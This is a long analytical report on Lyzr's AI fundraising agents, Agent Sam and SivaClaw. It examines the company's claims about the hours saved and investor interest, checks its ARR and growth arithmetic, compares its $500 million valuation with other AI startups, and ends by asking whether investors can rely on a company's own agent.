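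*Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) tested models on 537 questions of the kind a junior analyst handles, from looking up a figure to analysing trends and building financial projections. Bigeard and colleagues wrote the questions with people from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms. The models could search the web and the SEC's EDGAR database. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. Anthropic reported 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, and 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Stronger models have come out since.

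Neither test closely resembles Agent Sam's job. Sam searched one company's documents instead of thousands of long filings, and it had prepared answers to the most common questions. On those questions it should have done much better than 60%, and probably better than the average founder would when tired. Questions without prepared answers are closer to the harder benchmark, especially when they require a calculation or information from several documents. Investment memos are also closer to that benchmark, since they are long and contain dozens of claims.

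Even a low error rate can produce many wrong answers over a fundraise. If an agent gets 1% of its answers wrong and the errors are independent, an investor who asks 20 questions has an 18% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.99²⁰). At 5%, the chance is 64%. If 130 investors ask 20 questions each, an error rate of 1% means about 26 wrong answers. Most would be harmless slips about a date or a product feature. A wrong figure for revenue or customer losses is more serious, so the error rate on the dozen numbers that determine the price is more useful to an investor than the average rate.

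### What is known about SivaClaw

Lyzr's LinkedIn post lists SivaClaw's tasks but doesn't explain how it did them, claiming only that it "read the room better than most people would". Pulse 2.0 adds that it could read investors' responses, adapt its communication and manage a pipeline of prospects. According to Inc. Russia, Lyzr's engineers in Bangalore built the agent, and it also tracked which pitch deck slides people looked at longest.

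The only detailed description of SivaClaw's design comes from Ellison's article, the one with the apparent AI byline. It describes three layers (core instructions, a Qdrant database, and live data from Stripe, HubSpot and Carta), with Claude as the model. The 2025 playbook gives all of these details for Agent Sam, along with the 180 hours of work and the 80% of early questions that Ellison credits to SivaClaw. Ellison names no source for the design, and most likely the article attributed the older agent's specifications to the newer one. Lyzr may well have reused the design, but Ellison's article isn't evidence that it did.

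The playbook's later chapters give a plausible picture of a bigger agent. They advise founders to add specialized agents once the first one works. One researches each fund and writes a one-page briefing, another controls access to the data room, and a third scores every investor based on emails, calls and chats. A manager agent coordinates them, and an investor who scores above 80 can get special treatment. This resembles the pipeline management that Pulse 2.0 attributes to SivaClaw. Tracking how long investors spend on each slide requires only software like DocSend's, not a language model. "Reading the room" could mean little more than combining those times with the tone of an investor's messages.

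Drafting memos is the main task with no counterpart in the playbook. An agent could do it with the same parts, by searching for material on each section of the memo, such as market, product and finances, and writing from the results. The memos were presumably harder to get right than the chat, because a memo has to argue a case and weigh risks, and a store full of the company's own sales material contains much more about its strengths than about its risks.

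The name may be a clue that it runs continuously. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a free AI assistant that people run on their own machines, became very popular with programmers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* uses "claw" as a general term for an agent that keeps working in the background. Most agents wait for a request, complete it and stop, as Agent Sam did. An agent that follows up with 130 investors over several weeks would be more useful if it ran continuously.

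Lyzr's free tool for building agents, GitAgent, was originally named GitClaw, according to the *GitAgent* documentation. It keeps an agent's instructions and memory as files in a repository, an archive that records every change, and a person can review each change before it takes effect. If Lyzr built SivaClaw on this tool, it would have a dated record of the agent's instructions and memory on any day of the fundraise. Nothing public connects the two except their similar names. Lyzr's undated index of its open-source projects lists GitAgent and the standard behind it, OpenGAP, but not SivaClaw, whose code Surendira had said the company planned to release.

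## How much of the fundraising did the agent do?

In each round, an agent answered a large share of investors' early questions, and people did nearly everything else, from making first contact to agreeing the price. Based on Lyzr's own figures for the 2025 Series A, Agent Sam may have saved the founders between a quarter and a half of their fundraising time, not counting the work of building it. Nothing Lyzr has published shows that either agent brought in money the company would not have raised anyway.

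### Hours saved in the Series A

Lyzr has published far more about the Series A than about the Series B. In its November 2025 playbook, Lyzr reported that Agent Sam had engaged more than 30 qualified investors, that 10 investors reached due diligence, and that the agent handled 60 to 70% of investor interactions. It also claimed that the time spent on repetitive questions fell by 90%, from more than 120 hours to 40.

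The 90% figure is wrong. Going from 120 hours to 40 is a 67% cut. The playbook also puts the usual burden at up to 180 hours, and going from 180 to 40 is a 78% cut. To save 90% and still have 40 hours left, the founders would have had to start with 400. Even the 120-hour figure is too high. Lyzr gets its range of 120 to 180 hours by assuming 10 to 15 hours a week for two to three months, but 10 hours a week for two months is under 90 hours.

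A saving of two-thirds would still be worth having, and we can estimate its effect on the whole fundraise from the playbook's numbers. According to the playbook, these repeated questions take up 40 to 60% of founders' time. That matches 10 to 15 hours a week only if the total is 25 hours, so Lyzr presumably means time spent on fundraising. At 25 hours a week, a three-month fundraise takes about 300 hours. Agent Sam would then have saved 80 to 140 of them, or 27 to 47%.

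Lyzr doesn't count the weeks its staff spent preparing the agent's answers. According to the playbook, trying a first agent takes 40 hours, and subtracting those would leave a net saving of 40 to 100 hours, or 13 to 33%. But some of the preparation wasn't extra work, because a company without an agent also has to prepare its answers. Lyzr could also reuse many of them in its next round.

The claimed 60 to 70% of interactions is an even weaker measure of effort, because it counts a typed question and an hour-long meeting as one interaction each. If an investor asks the agent 20 questions and has ten calls with the founders, the agent has handled two-thirds of the interactions. But if each question would have taken a founder three minutes and each call lasts an hour, the agent has done one hour of work out of eleven.

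### Who invested, and how they knew Lyzr

Ten of about 30 investors in due diligence is a much higher rate than in the survey by Gompers and colleagues, where venture firms took only about one in 25 of the companies they considered that far. But Lyzr counted only "qualified" investors, who had probably shown some interest already, and it doesn't say how many it approached or turned away.

Eight investors took part in the round, according to Lyzr's *We’ve raised $8M Series A to bring Agentic Operating System to Enterprises*. Lyzr doesn't say which of them, if any, first met the company through the agent. Several had other reasons to know it. Accenture was already delivering Lyzr's product to clients and sharing the revenue, according to the July 2025 release in Journal of Cyber Policy. The same release mentions Lyzr's place in that year's FinTech Innovation Lab in New York, which Accenture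 founded with another of the eight investors, the Partnership Fund for New York City. A third investor, Firstsource, announced that it was building Lyzr's agents into its own operations.

Ahmed makes the boldest claim for Agent Sam in *How We Got 20+ VC Intros in a Holiday Week (with AI)*, a post promoting the agent's public launch. Ahmed wrote that Lyzr had quietly shared the agent with "a small circle of VCs", and that within days more than 20 of them expressed interest in leading or co-leading the round. The title calls these introductions, which would be much less impressive because an introduction is only a first contact. And if Lyzr could send these investors the agent, it already knew how to reach them.

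Surendira gave a different account in July 2026, telling GetLatka that raising the round was "pretty hard" because he was an immigrant founder based outside the San Francisco Bay Area and had no network there. He said Lyzr had to raise the money "purely" on the growth of its recurring revenue. More than 20 serious offers to lead would have made the round easy, so the two accounts are compatible only if most of that early interest came to nothing, as often happens.

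### Two weeks, and $15 million

Narayan says in Vishwakarma's *No pitch decks. No investor calls* that Agent Sam cut a one-month fundraising cycle to two weeks, but this can't be true of the whole round. Lyzr launched the agent publicly on 10 July 2025, when it already had some investor interest. Chowdhry (2025), in *Lyzr*, reported the finished round on 30 October, 16 weeks later. Companies often wait before announcing a round, and Surendira dates the lead investor's term sheet to the third quarter, so the round probably took less than 16 weeks. Narayan may have meant the time from an investor's first question to a term sheet, which could have been two weeks.

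His one-month baseline is also doubtful. In the playbook, answering questions takes two to three months, and the deals in the older surveys took about 12 weeks from start to finish. Narayan's claim is plausible if some early stage normally takes a month, but Lyzr has not defined that stage or given dates for a fundraise without the agent.

The discrepancy in the size of the round is plainer. On 22 July 2025, 12 days after the launch, Lyzr's engineer credited the agent with a $15 million round. The round was still open then, and it eventually brought in $8 million. The playbook later repeated the $15 million figure.

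Most likely, the $15 million that the agent is said to have helped raise was the target, and the marketing staff never corrected the figure. The round raised $8 million. The $15 million is unlikely to include the Series A+, which brings the total to $14.5 million, because that round took place in February 2026, months after both texts appeared. Raising less than planned doesn't necessarily mean that investors were reluctant. At the $50 million valuation Surendira gives for the Series A, the existing owners would have given up 23 to 30% of the company to raise $15 million, depending on whether the valuation included the new cash. They gave up 14 to 16% to raise $8 million.

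### What the Series B figures count

The figures for SivaClaw are larger but vaguer. Lyzr wrote in Pulse 2.0 that the agent "fielded 130+ investors", but that would count an investor who asked one question and left the same as one who spent weeks in the data room. Lyzr reported how many investors reached due diligence for the Series A but has not done so for the Series B, where that number would be the most informative. At the Series A's rate, more than 40 of the 130 would have reached due diligence, compared with about five expected for an average company.

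The investors also seem to have contacted Lyzr first. SiliconANGLE, summarizing Bloomberg, describes an agent that processes inbound queries about the round. Pulse 2.0 says the agent also did early outreach, but the post it reproduces doesn't mention any. The distinction matters because answering an investor who has already written in is much easier than persuading a stranger to reply.

Before Lyzr built fundraising agents, it sold Jazon, an agent that wrote to potential customers and was supposed to book sales meetings. Customers signed contracts worth $4 million a year within three months, Surendira told GetLatka, but Lyzr dropped the product in October 2024 because such agents could send mass email and could not reliably get meetings. He said a customer's decision to meet depends on things like the product's maturity and price. An investor's decision presumably depends on similar things.

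The memos are hard to assess. In its post, Lyzr said that SivaClaw "drafted the memos", while The Next Web reported only that the agent helped draft dozens of them. That count doesn't show how heavily Lyzr's staff edited the memos or whether any fund used one. A memo from the company itself is more like a long pitch deck than a colleague's opinion, although it could save a junior analyst a day of assembling facts.

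The slide tracking that Inc. Russia reported is a standard feature of document-sharing tools like DocSend. An agent might put the timings to use, for example by preparing a founder for questions about the slide on competitors, but Lyzr has not described SivaClaw doing so.

The $400 million of interest is the most impressive figure and the hardest to interpret. It could mean that 130 investors offered an average of about $3 million each, that four funds each offered to take the whole round, or something in between. Lyzr hasn't disclosed how many investors named a sum, whether they had accepted a $500 million valuation when they did, or whether the total includes existing shareholders such as Accenture. Investors may also ask for more than they want in a popular round because they expect to receive less than they ask for. The figure is a rough measure of demand for Lyzr's shares, but it doesn't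 show how much of that demand the agent created.

Surendira said only that the agent had noticeably accelerated the early work, according to Inc. Russia. Ellison writes that SivaClaw cut a typical five-to-six-month cycle to eight weeks, but gives no source for either number. The fundraise also hasn't ended, so its total length is unknown. If the talks began in mid-May and the round was still open in early December, it had already taken longer than the typical cycle.

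### What people did

When Lyzr announced its Series A, it wrote, "We replaced our pitch deck with an AI agent," and said there had been no cold emails or long investor calls. The playbook, published within a week of the press reports, lists the pitch deck first among the documents an agent needs and quotes Narayan as saying, "No one is writing a US$2 million check without talking to the founder."

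The playbook gives a much more believable account, in which people did many jobs. They sent investors the link to the agent's page by email, on LinkedIn or through mutual acquaintances. Surendira recorded a 12-minute video interview, with Agent Sam asking the questions, so that investors could hear from a founder before meeting one. Investors who wanted to go further filled in a form, which Lyzr's team reviewed. The founders took over for the last 30% of interactions, including negotiating the terms. Lyzr also advises other founders to read their agent's conversation logs every week.

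The division of labour appears to have been similar in 2026. Lyzr's staff joined the later talks and handled the final terms, according to Inc. Russia. Lyzr says its founders still avoided the usual trips to Sand Hill Road, the street in Menlo Park, California, where many venture firms have their offices. That would have saved them a lot of time, but founders have raised money over video calls since the pandemic, so the saving can't all be attributed to SivaClaw.

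In its July 2026 post, Lyzr wrote of both rounds, "The agent starts the conversation. People finish it." People did finish the conversations, as Narayan had already said of the Series A, but the agent started them only in a narrow sense. In the Series A, somebody at Lyzr or an acquaintance had usually made contact before the investor typed anything to the agent. Agent Sam mostly worked after an investor had become curious and before a founder needed to spend an hour on the phone.

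### Other reasons for investors' attention

Narayan called Agent Sam "a great marketing channel and a way to get a foot in the door", according to Vishwakarma. That probably describes part of its value. A startup that sells agents and raises money with one gives reporters a story and investors a chance to try the product. Lyzr publicized the agent to investors and also launched it as a free product for other founders. One commenter on Product Hunt called the launch "Clever marketing while being useful". But the audience there was small, with 153 followers for the listing and 39 views for Ahmed's post about the 20 investors.

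Publicity about SivaClaw can't explain the $400 million, because the investors had come forward before the first press report about the agent, which already included that figure. Publicity about Agent Sam may have helped, and so may Bloomberg's report on Lyzr's funding in March 2026.

Lyzr's growth is a simpler explanation. By Surendira's account, annual recurring revenue rose from $3.5 million in February 2026 to $12 million at the end of June, and investors were eager to buy shares in companies that sell agents. Lyzr could also point to Accenture's repeated investments. When Surendira discussed Lyzr's fundraising with GetLatka the day before the SivaClaw story broke, he talked about revenue, customers and partners but didn't mention either agent.

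The Series A+, which Lyzr raised between its Series A and Series B, offers a rough comparison. In its March 2026 release on that round, Lyzr wrote about revenue growth and demand from large companies, and did not say that an agent had helped raise the money.

| Round | Agent credited | Amount | Valuation | Change in valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2025 | Agent Sam | $8 million | $50 million | – |
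| Series A+, February 2026 | None mentioned | $6.5 million or $14.5 million | $250 million | 5 times |
| Series B, July 2026 | SivaClaw | $100 million sought | About $500 million reported | 2 times |

Lyzr's biggest jump in valuation thus came in the Series A+, for which it claimed no help from an agent. The round shows that investors would pay a much higher price for Lyzr without a widely advertised fundraising agent, but it doesn't show that the agents were useless. Accenture, which led the round, and Rocketship, which had led the Series A and invested again, didn't need an agent to explain what Lyzr does. Agent Sam may also have kept answering questions without anyone mentioning it.

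### How to measure the agent's effect

A fair test would compare similar investors with and without access to the agent. As the 130 investors got in touch, Lyzr could have randomly sent half to SivaClaw and half to a member of staff with the same documents. It could then have compared how many in each group reached a second meeting, how many days that took and how many hours its staff spent on each investor.

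With 65 investors in each group, such a test would reveal only large effects on investors' decisions. If one in five normally reached a second meeting, the agent would have to raise that to more than two in five for the test to detect the difference reliably. Savings in staff time would be easier to detect. Few founders would want to experiment on the people they hope will fund them, and investors who know each other might compare their experiences. A study covering many startups would have a larger sample, but companies that build their own fundraising agent probably differ from the rest in other ways.

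Lyzr has logs of the agent's conversations, so it could check without an experiment how often investors asked a founder a question the agent had already answered. If most of them asked about revenue again on the first call, the agent had informed them but saved the founder little time. Lyzr could also match the logs against its list of shareholders to count how many of the eventual investors had used the agent before they met anyone at the company.

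### Other agents in venture capital

Boardy, a company whose AI introduces people to one another, works at an earlier stage than Agent Sam. According to Boardy's *Warm intros to investors, customers, talent and jobs*, a founder uses WhatsApp or another messaging service to tell the software what kind of investor to look for. Once both sides agree, the software introduces them and books the meeting. Because the investor has already agreed, Boardy avoids the task that Lyzr's sales agent failed at, getting strangers to meet. Accepted introductions are also a better measure than "investors fielded", because each one requires a decision from the investor. But that description doesn't include how many introductions lead to an investment, so Boardy's results can't serve as a benchmark for Lyzr's.

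Investors use agents too. Auren Hoffman's firm Flex Capital has more than 500 of them looking for companies to invest in, according to GTMnow's *Your First VC Meeting Will Be Agent-to-Agent*, and Hoffman predicted that by the end of 2026 founders' and investors' agents would hold the first meeting between themselves. Lyzr says one of its customers, the venture arm of a large technology company, uses more than 200 connected agents and has cut the time it spends finding and evaluating startups by 80%. Like Lyzr's claims about its own rounds, these figures measure activity and time saved, not whether anyone made a better investment.

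If investors start using agents to ask the questions, a count like Lyzr's 130 will be even weaker evidence of interest. Today, an investor who writes in has at least spent a few minutes on the company. A fund can use software to send 20 questions to every startup in a sector with almost no effort, even if none of its partners have heard of any of them.

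## Do Lyzr's figures support a $500 million valuation?

The $500 million valuation reported for Lyzr's Series B is about 42 times the annual recurring revenue (ARR) the company says it had at the end of June 2026. Investors paid comparable multiples for some other AI startups around that time, so the valuation is high but not unusual. It makes sense only if most of Lyzr's growth is still to come and its ARR consists of subscriptions customers already pay for. Lyzr's earlier statements about its revenue leave some doubt about the second condition.

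ARR is the yearly value of current subscriptions, and the revenue multiple is the valuation divided by ARR. The figures below come from Surendira's July interview with GetLatka, except the $500 million valuation, which he wouldn't discuss.

| Round | Valuation | ARR at the time | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, third quarter of 2025 | $50 million | $0.65 million | 77 |
| Series A+, February 2026 | $250 million | $3.5 million | 71 |
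| Series B, proposed in July 2026 | About $500 million | $12 million | 42 |

When Latka remarked on the first multiple, Surendira replied that Lyzr had a good pipeline of likely deals and that investors had looked at the ARR they expected the company to reach.

The multiple fell because ARR more than tripled between February and June while the valuation only doubled. A Series B investor would pay less per dollar of revenue than Accenture did in February. But the February valuation is a weak benchmark, because Lyzr sold only about 3% of the company in that round, according to GetLatka's *Lyzr AI Revenue, Valuation & Funding (2026)* (2026), and Accenture, which also earns money from installing Lyzr's software, didn't need to worry much about the price of a small stake. In the Series B, Lyzr wants investors to buy 17 to 20% of the company at twice the valuation.

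The multiple also depends on whether the $500 million includes the $100 million raised. If it does, investors are valuing the existing business at $400 million, or 33 times ARR.

### Checking the growth rates

Surendira said that ARR grew 300% in the last quarter of 2025, 300% again in the first quarter of 2026 and 200% in the second. Strictly, a 300% increase is a quadrupling and a 200% increase is a tripling, which would have turned $650,000 into $31 million. He evidently meant that ARR tripled, tripled again and then doubled:

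0.65 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 11.7

That is close enough to $12 million, and the February figure fits too. On this path, ARR would have been $1.95 million at the end of December and $5.85 million at the end of March, which puts it at about $3.4 million in mid-February. Surendira gave $3.5 million. Half-remembered numbers seldom fit together this well, so he was probably working from real internal figures. But the arithmetic can't show what Lyzr counts as ARR.

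His forecasts are harder to reconcile with the growth rate he gave. He expected $15 million in July, $20 million by the end of September and at least $30 million by the end of the year. He also agreed with Latka that Lyzr was adding between $1 million and $3 million of ARR a month. Six months at that rate would bring ARR to between $18 million and $30 million, so Lyzr would have to add $3 million every month to reach what Surendira called the minimum. He added that one large government deal could raise the year-end figure to $50 million, in which case that customer would provide about 40% of Lyzr's ARR.

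### Do 32 customers add up to $12 million?

Lyzr's figures only just support a $500 million valuation. Surendira told GetLatka that Lyzr's 32 large customers pay between $250,000 and $1 million a year, except for a federal agency that pays close to $2 million. The three deals Lyzr closed in June were worth $1 million a year each. If the agency isn't one of those three, these four customers pay about $5 million, and the other 28 must pay $7 million between them, or exactly $250,000 each, which is the bottom of the stated range.

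This leaves no room for smaller customers. In its July 2025 release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy, Lyzr counted 60 paying customers and mentioned self-serve plans at $19 and $99. Some of those customers may have left or moved to bigger contracts, and Lyzr may not count the rest in its $12 million. More likely, the $250,000 is rounded and a few of the 32 pay less.

An investor would worry more about Lyzr's reliance on a few customers. Four provide about 42% of ARR, and losing the federal agency would remove a sixth of it. Over 70% of ARR also dates from after the Series A+ in February, including a quarter from contracts signed in June, which means few customers can have faced a renewal decision. Surendira said large customers sign three-year deals, which should help if they can't cancel early, but he didn't give a renewal rate.

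ARR also exceeds revenue in a company growing this fast. A contract worth $1 million a year, signed on 20 June, adds $1 million to June's ARR but only about $27,000 to June's revenue.

Companies also differ in what they count as ARR. When Glean, which sells AI search to large companies, announced $200 million of ARR, its chief executive said the figure covered only software subscriptions, not consulting or services, according to Fortune (2025). Surendira did not specify what Lyzr's figure covers. Lyzr sends engineers to customers and has begun to sell hardware, and an investor would value income from either at a much lower multiple than income from software subscriptions.

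Surendira claims a 95% gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. This is some evidence that the $12 million is nearly all software, because the components of Lyzr's Optimus appliance cost about half its price and large hardware sales would lower the margin. A 95% margin is very high for a company selling agents, since every request to a hosted language model costs money, but it is possible if customers run the software in their own cloud and pay for the models themselves. Lyzr may also count its engineers' salaries as a sales or development expense, which would raise the gross margin without raising profit.

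Surendira's claim that Lyzr would break even within 30 days is plausible on these numbers. Revenue of $1 million a month at a 95% margin leaves $950,000 a month, or about $7,300 for each of the 130 employees Lyzr had in March. That could cover salaries, since most of the engineers are in Bangalore, but it also has to cover Lyzr's other expenses.

### Two ARR figures for 2025

In its July 2025 release, Lyzr reported ARR of $1.5 million and said it expected $2 million by the end of that quarter. The investor page that featured Agent Sam also displayed "Live ARR: $1.5M", according to Lyzr's playbook. A year later, Surendira told GetLatka that ARR in that quarter was $650,000, less than half the $1.5 million Lyzr had reported.

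One possible explanation is the difference between contracted and live ARR. Contracted ARR includes a deal from the day the customer signs, even if the customer is still on a free trial. Live ARR includes only active subscriptions that customers are paying for. Lyzr had used the contracted measure before. CXL's *How an AI startup grew from $0 to $3M ARR* describes its early growth in terms of contracted ARR, and Surendira uses the same term for the $4 million of contracts for Jazon, Lyzr's discontinued sales agent. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, paid for the first three months of each of those contracts, and the customer was supposed to pay for the other nine. Surendira says that after dropping Jazon, Lyzr ended 2024 with no revenue.

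Lyzr didn't always make the distinction in public. In a June 2024 release, it wrote that its ARR had grown from $18,000 in January to $1.5 million in June, without calling any of it contracted.

The word "live" on the investor page counts against this explanation, unless it meant only that the page updated itself. The $650,000 may instead cover only Agent Studio, which Lyzr launched in January 2025, while the $1.5 million included older work. Surendira was talking about Agent Studio when he gave the lower figure. He had just said that its first 25 customers paid $10,000 a year, which accounts for the $250,000 of ARR he gave for March 2025. He may also have misremembered.

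If ARR was $1.5 million rather than $650,000, the Series A investors paid 33 times ARR instead of 77, and ARR has since grown eightfold instead of eighteenfold. Eightfold growth in under a year is still exceptional. The more important question is whether today's $12 million is contracted or live. If only 43% of it were live, the same ratio as $650,000 to $1.5 million, live ARR would be $5.2 million and the $500 million valuation would be 96 times that. Nothing suggests that this is the case, but it shows how much the multiple depends on the definition of ARR. An investor could quickly check by comparing the list of contracts and their start dates with invoices and bank receipts.

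Lyzr's record as a forecaster is less ambiguous.

| Forecast | When Lyzr made it | What Surendira later reported |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million ARR by the end of 2024 | June 2024 | Zero |
| $2 million ARR in the third quarter of 2025 | July 2025 | $650,000 |
| $7 million ARR by February 2026 | Autumn 2025 | $3.5 million |
| Break-even by August 2025 | July 2025 | Still 30 days away in July 2026 |

The $7 million target comes from Vishwakarma's article on the Series A. On the investor page, Lyzr had promised to reach the same sum even sooner, by the end of 2025. It passed $7 million late, probably in April or May. Startups routinely miss their forecasts, but a buyer paying for future revenue should still discount the $30 million forecast to account for the delay.

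### How much Lyzr had raised before

Lyzr's funding history is also unclear, because its March release and Surendira's interview differ on whether the $14.5 million was for the Series A+ alone or for the Series A and A+ combined. PYMNTS's *Lyzr Valuation Jumps to $250 Million as Enterprises Deploy AI Agents* and Finovate's *Agentic AI Infrastructure Firm Lyzr AI Raises $14.5 Million* both treat the $14.5 million as new money on top of the $8 million Series A. Neither settles the question, because PYMNTS took the amount from Bloomberg, which got it from Lyzr, and Finovate probably relied on the same announcement.

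Surendira's version is more likely to be right. The figures he gave for the two rounds, $8 million and $6.5 million, add up to $14.5 million, so the release may have mistakenly given the running total as the size of the latest round.

Even his total leaves out an earlier $2 million investment, described in SignalBase's *Lyzr Secures $2 Million in Pre-Seed Funding*. With that investment, Lyzr had raised about $16.5 million before the Series B, or about $25 million if the March release was correct. In February 2026, apparently before the Series A+, Yadav reported a total of $10.5 million, which is $500,000 more than the pre-seed round and the Series A combined.

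These discrepancies hardly affect what Lyzr is worth. But the size of a past round is among the easiest facts for a company to get right, and an investor who finds two different figures for it will look harder at the numbers that are more difficult to get right.

### What investors paid for other AI companies

Buyers of whole companies usually pay much less than 42 times revenue. Ansari (2026), in *AI Valuation Multiples 2026*, found that private AI companies sold between 2015 and 2025 went for a median of 7.4 times revenue, and private software companies for 3.4 times. At 7.4 times its ARR, Lyzr would be worth $89 million. But the AI median comes from only 22 sales, and few companies for sale were probably growing nearly as fast as Lyzr. Ansari also notes that the valuations of AI companies in the news are far higher and mostly come from funding rounds.

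Funding rounds are the fairer comparison. Voronoi's undated *AI multiples are multiplying traditional multiples* gives a median of 24 times revenue for AI unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) and 10 times for other unicorns. VCBeast (2026) puts a typical Series B in 2026 at 10 to 20 times ARR, compared with 40 to 60 times in 2021, and says AI companies get two to three times the usual valuation. VCBeast's figures imply 20 to 60 times ARR for an AI company's Series B, with Lyzr near the middle, but they are rough and shouldn't carry much weight.

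Glean is a firmer comparison. Investors valued it at just over $7 billion in June 2025. Its ARR was about $100 million that March and $200 million in December, so they paid between about 35 and 70 times ARR. Glean was founded in 2019 and had many times Lyzr's revenue, so it was a safer investment at a similar multiple.

Rox, another seller of AI agents, raised the round closest to Lyzr's in size and timing. Quasim (2026) reported on 11 November, in *Rox raises $100 million at $1.3 billion valuation to challenge Salesforce*, that Rox had raised a $100 million Series B led by General Catalyst and March Capital. Rox said that its ARR had grown more than tenfold in its first year on the market but didn't disclose the amount. It would need about $31 million of ARR for its multiple to be as low as Lyzr's. Rox also reported net revenue retention of more than 700%, meaning its existing large customers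 now pay over seven times what they paid a year earlier. Lyzr hasn't given an equivalent figure.

Rox sells agents that find potential customers and arrange meetings, work that Lyzr gave up on when it dropped Jazon. Two years later, investors valued Rox at more than twice the valuation Lyzr was asking for.

### Why investors pay for growth

An investor who buys shares at 42 times ARR expects the multiple to shrink as revenue grows. A $500 million valuation will be 17 times ARR if Lyzr reaches $30 million of ARR by the end of the year, and 10 times if it reaches $50 million. The investor Tunguz (2025) attributed the gap between public and private valuations largely to differences in growth. In January 2025, the median listed AI software company traded at 11.2 times expected revenue, compared with 5.5 times for other software.

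Suppose a fund buys at a $500 million valuation and wants five times its money in five years, because many of its other investments will fail. Lyzr would then have to be worth $2.5 billion, if we ignore the shares it would issue in later rounds. If buyers pay 10 times ARR, Lyzr needs $250 million of ARR, which means growing 84% a year for five years. At Ansari's median of 7.4 times, it needs $338 million of ARR and growth of 95% a year.

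Lyzr's recent growth was much faster than that. By Surendira's figures, ARR rose eighteenfold in nine months, and the price of a typical contract rose from $10,000 to $250,000 in little more than a year. Lyzr says it won recent deals against Palantir and Databricks, and Accenture, which knows the product well, keeps investing. CB Insights, a market-research company, put Lyzr on its 2026 list of 100 promising AI startups. This is weaker support, because the selection criteria include a company's investors and the briefings it submits (Lyzr, 2026).

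The case against the price is that growing fast from a tiny base is much easier than growing fast for five years. Three large contracts raised Lyzr's ARR by a third in June. At $100 million of ARR, the same monthly growth would take 33 such contracts. Lyzr would also have to keep its current customers while Microsoft, Google and Amazon improve competing products. Surendira told GetLatka that Microsoft and Google were at least 12 months behind Lyzr's product plans, but a five-year investment needs a longer lead.

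Lyzr's $500 million valuation is defensible if the $12 million is live software revenue and the large customers renew. An investor who couldn't verify the first condition, or who thought the June contracts were unusual, would have good reason to offer much less.

### The money available in 2026

Lyzr was raising money in a very generous market. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that startups on the company's platform raised $30.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and more than 60% of that went to AI companies. The $400 million of investor interest that Lyzr claimed is about 2% of what those AI companies raised that quarter. Carta also found that founders were giving up smaller stakes and getting better terms.

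Other companies working on AI agents raised large sums that summer. *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents* (Gerut, 2026) described a company that raised the amount Lyzr was seeking, two weeks after the news of Lyzr's round. Parallel, a web-search company for agents founded by Twitter's former chief executive Parag Agrawal, had recently raised $100 million at a $2 billion valuation (Fortune, 2026). The investor Vinod Khosla wanted "to buy every available dollar of the round" when Runlayer, which helps companies monitor and control their agents, was raising its $30 million Series A (Fortune, 2026).

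TechCrunch's *An AI agent startup just let its agent run its $100M fundraise* (2026) called the raise "proof, evidently, that the product actually works". Abundant capital explains investors' interest at least as well, but not completely, because the money went to relatively few companies. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data in The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). A startup without Lyzr's reported growth could have found it very hard to raise money in the same market.

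PitchBook's figures also make the proposed price look less extreme. In 2026 the median AI company raised money at 2.2 times its previous valuation, compared with 1.6 times for other companies. This ratio, called the step-up, normally compares the new pre-money valuation with the last post-money one. Lyzr's would be 2.0 if the $500 million is pre-money and 1.6 if it is post-money, both below the AI median. The speed is unusual, however, because the reported talks came only five months after the Series A+.

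### What the autumn share fall could mean

Shares in companies tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, when Lyzr's round may still have been open. Venture funds get their money back by selling their stakes to a larger company or on the stock market, so lower share prices reduce what they can expect to receive. PitchBook (2026) had warned in its first-quarter report that the highest private valuations would be hard to maintain once companies went public.

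Private prices usually take months to follow public ones. Rox announced its round in November, after much of the fall in public prices. Fortune's *VC funding* page lists two other AI startups, Daytona and Blacksmith, that reached $1 billion valuations in October. These rounds are weak evidence that investors stayed calm, because the investors may have agreed on the prices weeks or months earlier.

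A company that hasn't signed a deal is more exposed. The investors who expressed $400 million of interest in Lyzr weren't committed to investing, and one who was happy with a $500 million valuation in July could ask for a lower price in November or withdraw. Investors may also keep the headline valuation but demand better protection, such as the right to receive twice their money before other shareholders get anything if Lyzr is sold. Outsiders would still see a $500 million valuation, but the other shareholders' shares would be worth less.

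Growth could make up for a weaker market. If investors paid 28 times ARR instead of 42, Lyzr would be worth about $330 million on June's ARR but $560 million on the $20 million it had forecast for September. A company that has stopped losing money can also wait for a better offer. Lyzr could still have justified the July price by meeting its September target and breaking even as planned. But it had missed its earlier targets, and missing these would have left it asking for the same price with less revenue than forecast and in a worse market.

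## Can investors rely on a company's own agent, and who answers for its mistakes?

A company's agent is useful for learning what the company claims, but it is a poor way to check whether those claims are true. The company will usually have to answer for the agent's mistakes. But an investor may find it hard to recover money lost through an honest error, unless the same false statement appears in the contract for the shares.

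### The independence objection

Jeff Barnes, the chief executive of Angel Investors Network, wrote in July 2026 that "the entire premise of due diligence is independence," according to Ellison. Barnes argued that a company's own AI system shouldn't be the main source of facts for people deciding whether to send it $100 million, however good the system is. Ellison's article is the only known source for the quotation, and its author is apparently an AI, so the wording may be inexact.

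Ellison adds that SivaClaw removed two useful steps, in which a person at the company decides what to disclose and an investor has time to get suspicious. The first point is only half right, because Lyzr's staff still decided what Agent Sam could disclose, though they wrote the limits in advance, before they knew who was asking or why. The second point is stronger. Unlike an instant reply, a four-day wait for a revenue breakdown gives an investor time to call a former employee and may make them wonder why the answer took so long.

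Investors also learn from watching a founder answer questions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily. Many said they judge founders partly by how the founders handle uncomfortable questions. An agent uses the same even tone to answer a question about a lost customer as one about office locations.

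Ellison also writes that no auditor, law firm or other third party verified the figures SivaClaw gave, but offers no evidence. Investors' lawyers and accountants check figures in private, and the round may not have reached the stage where they start.

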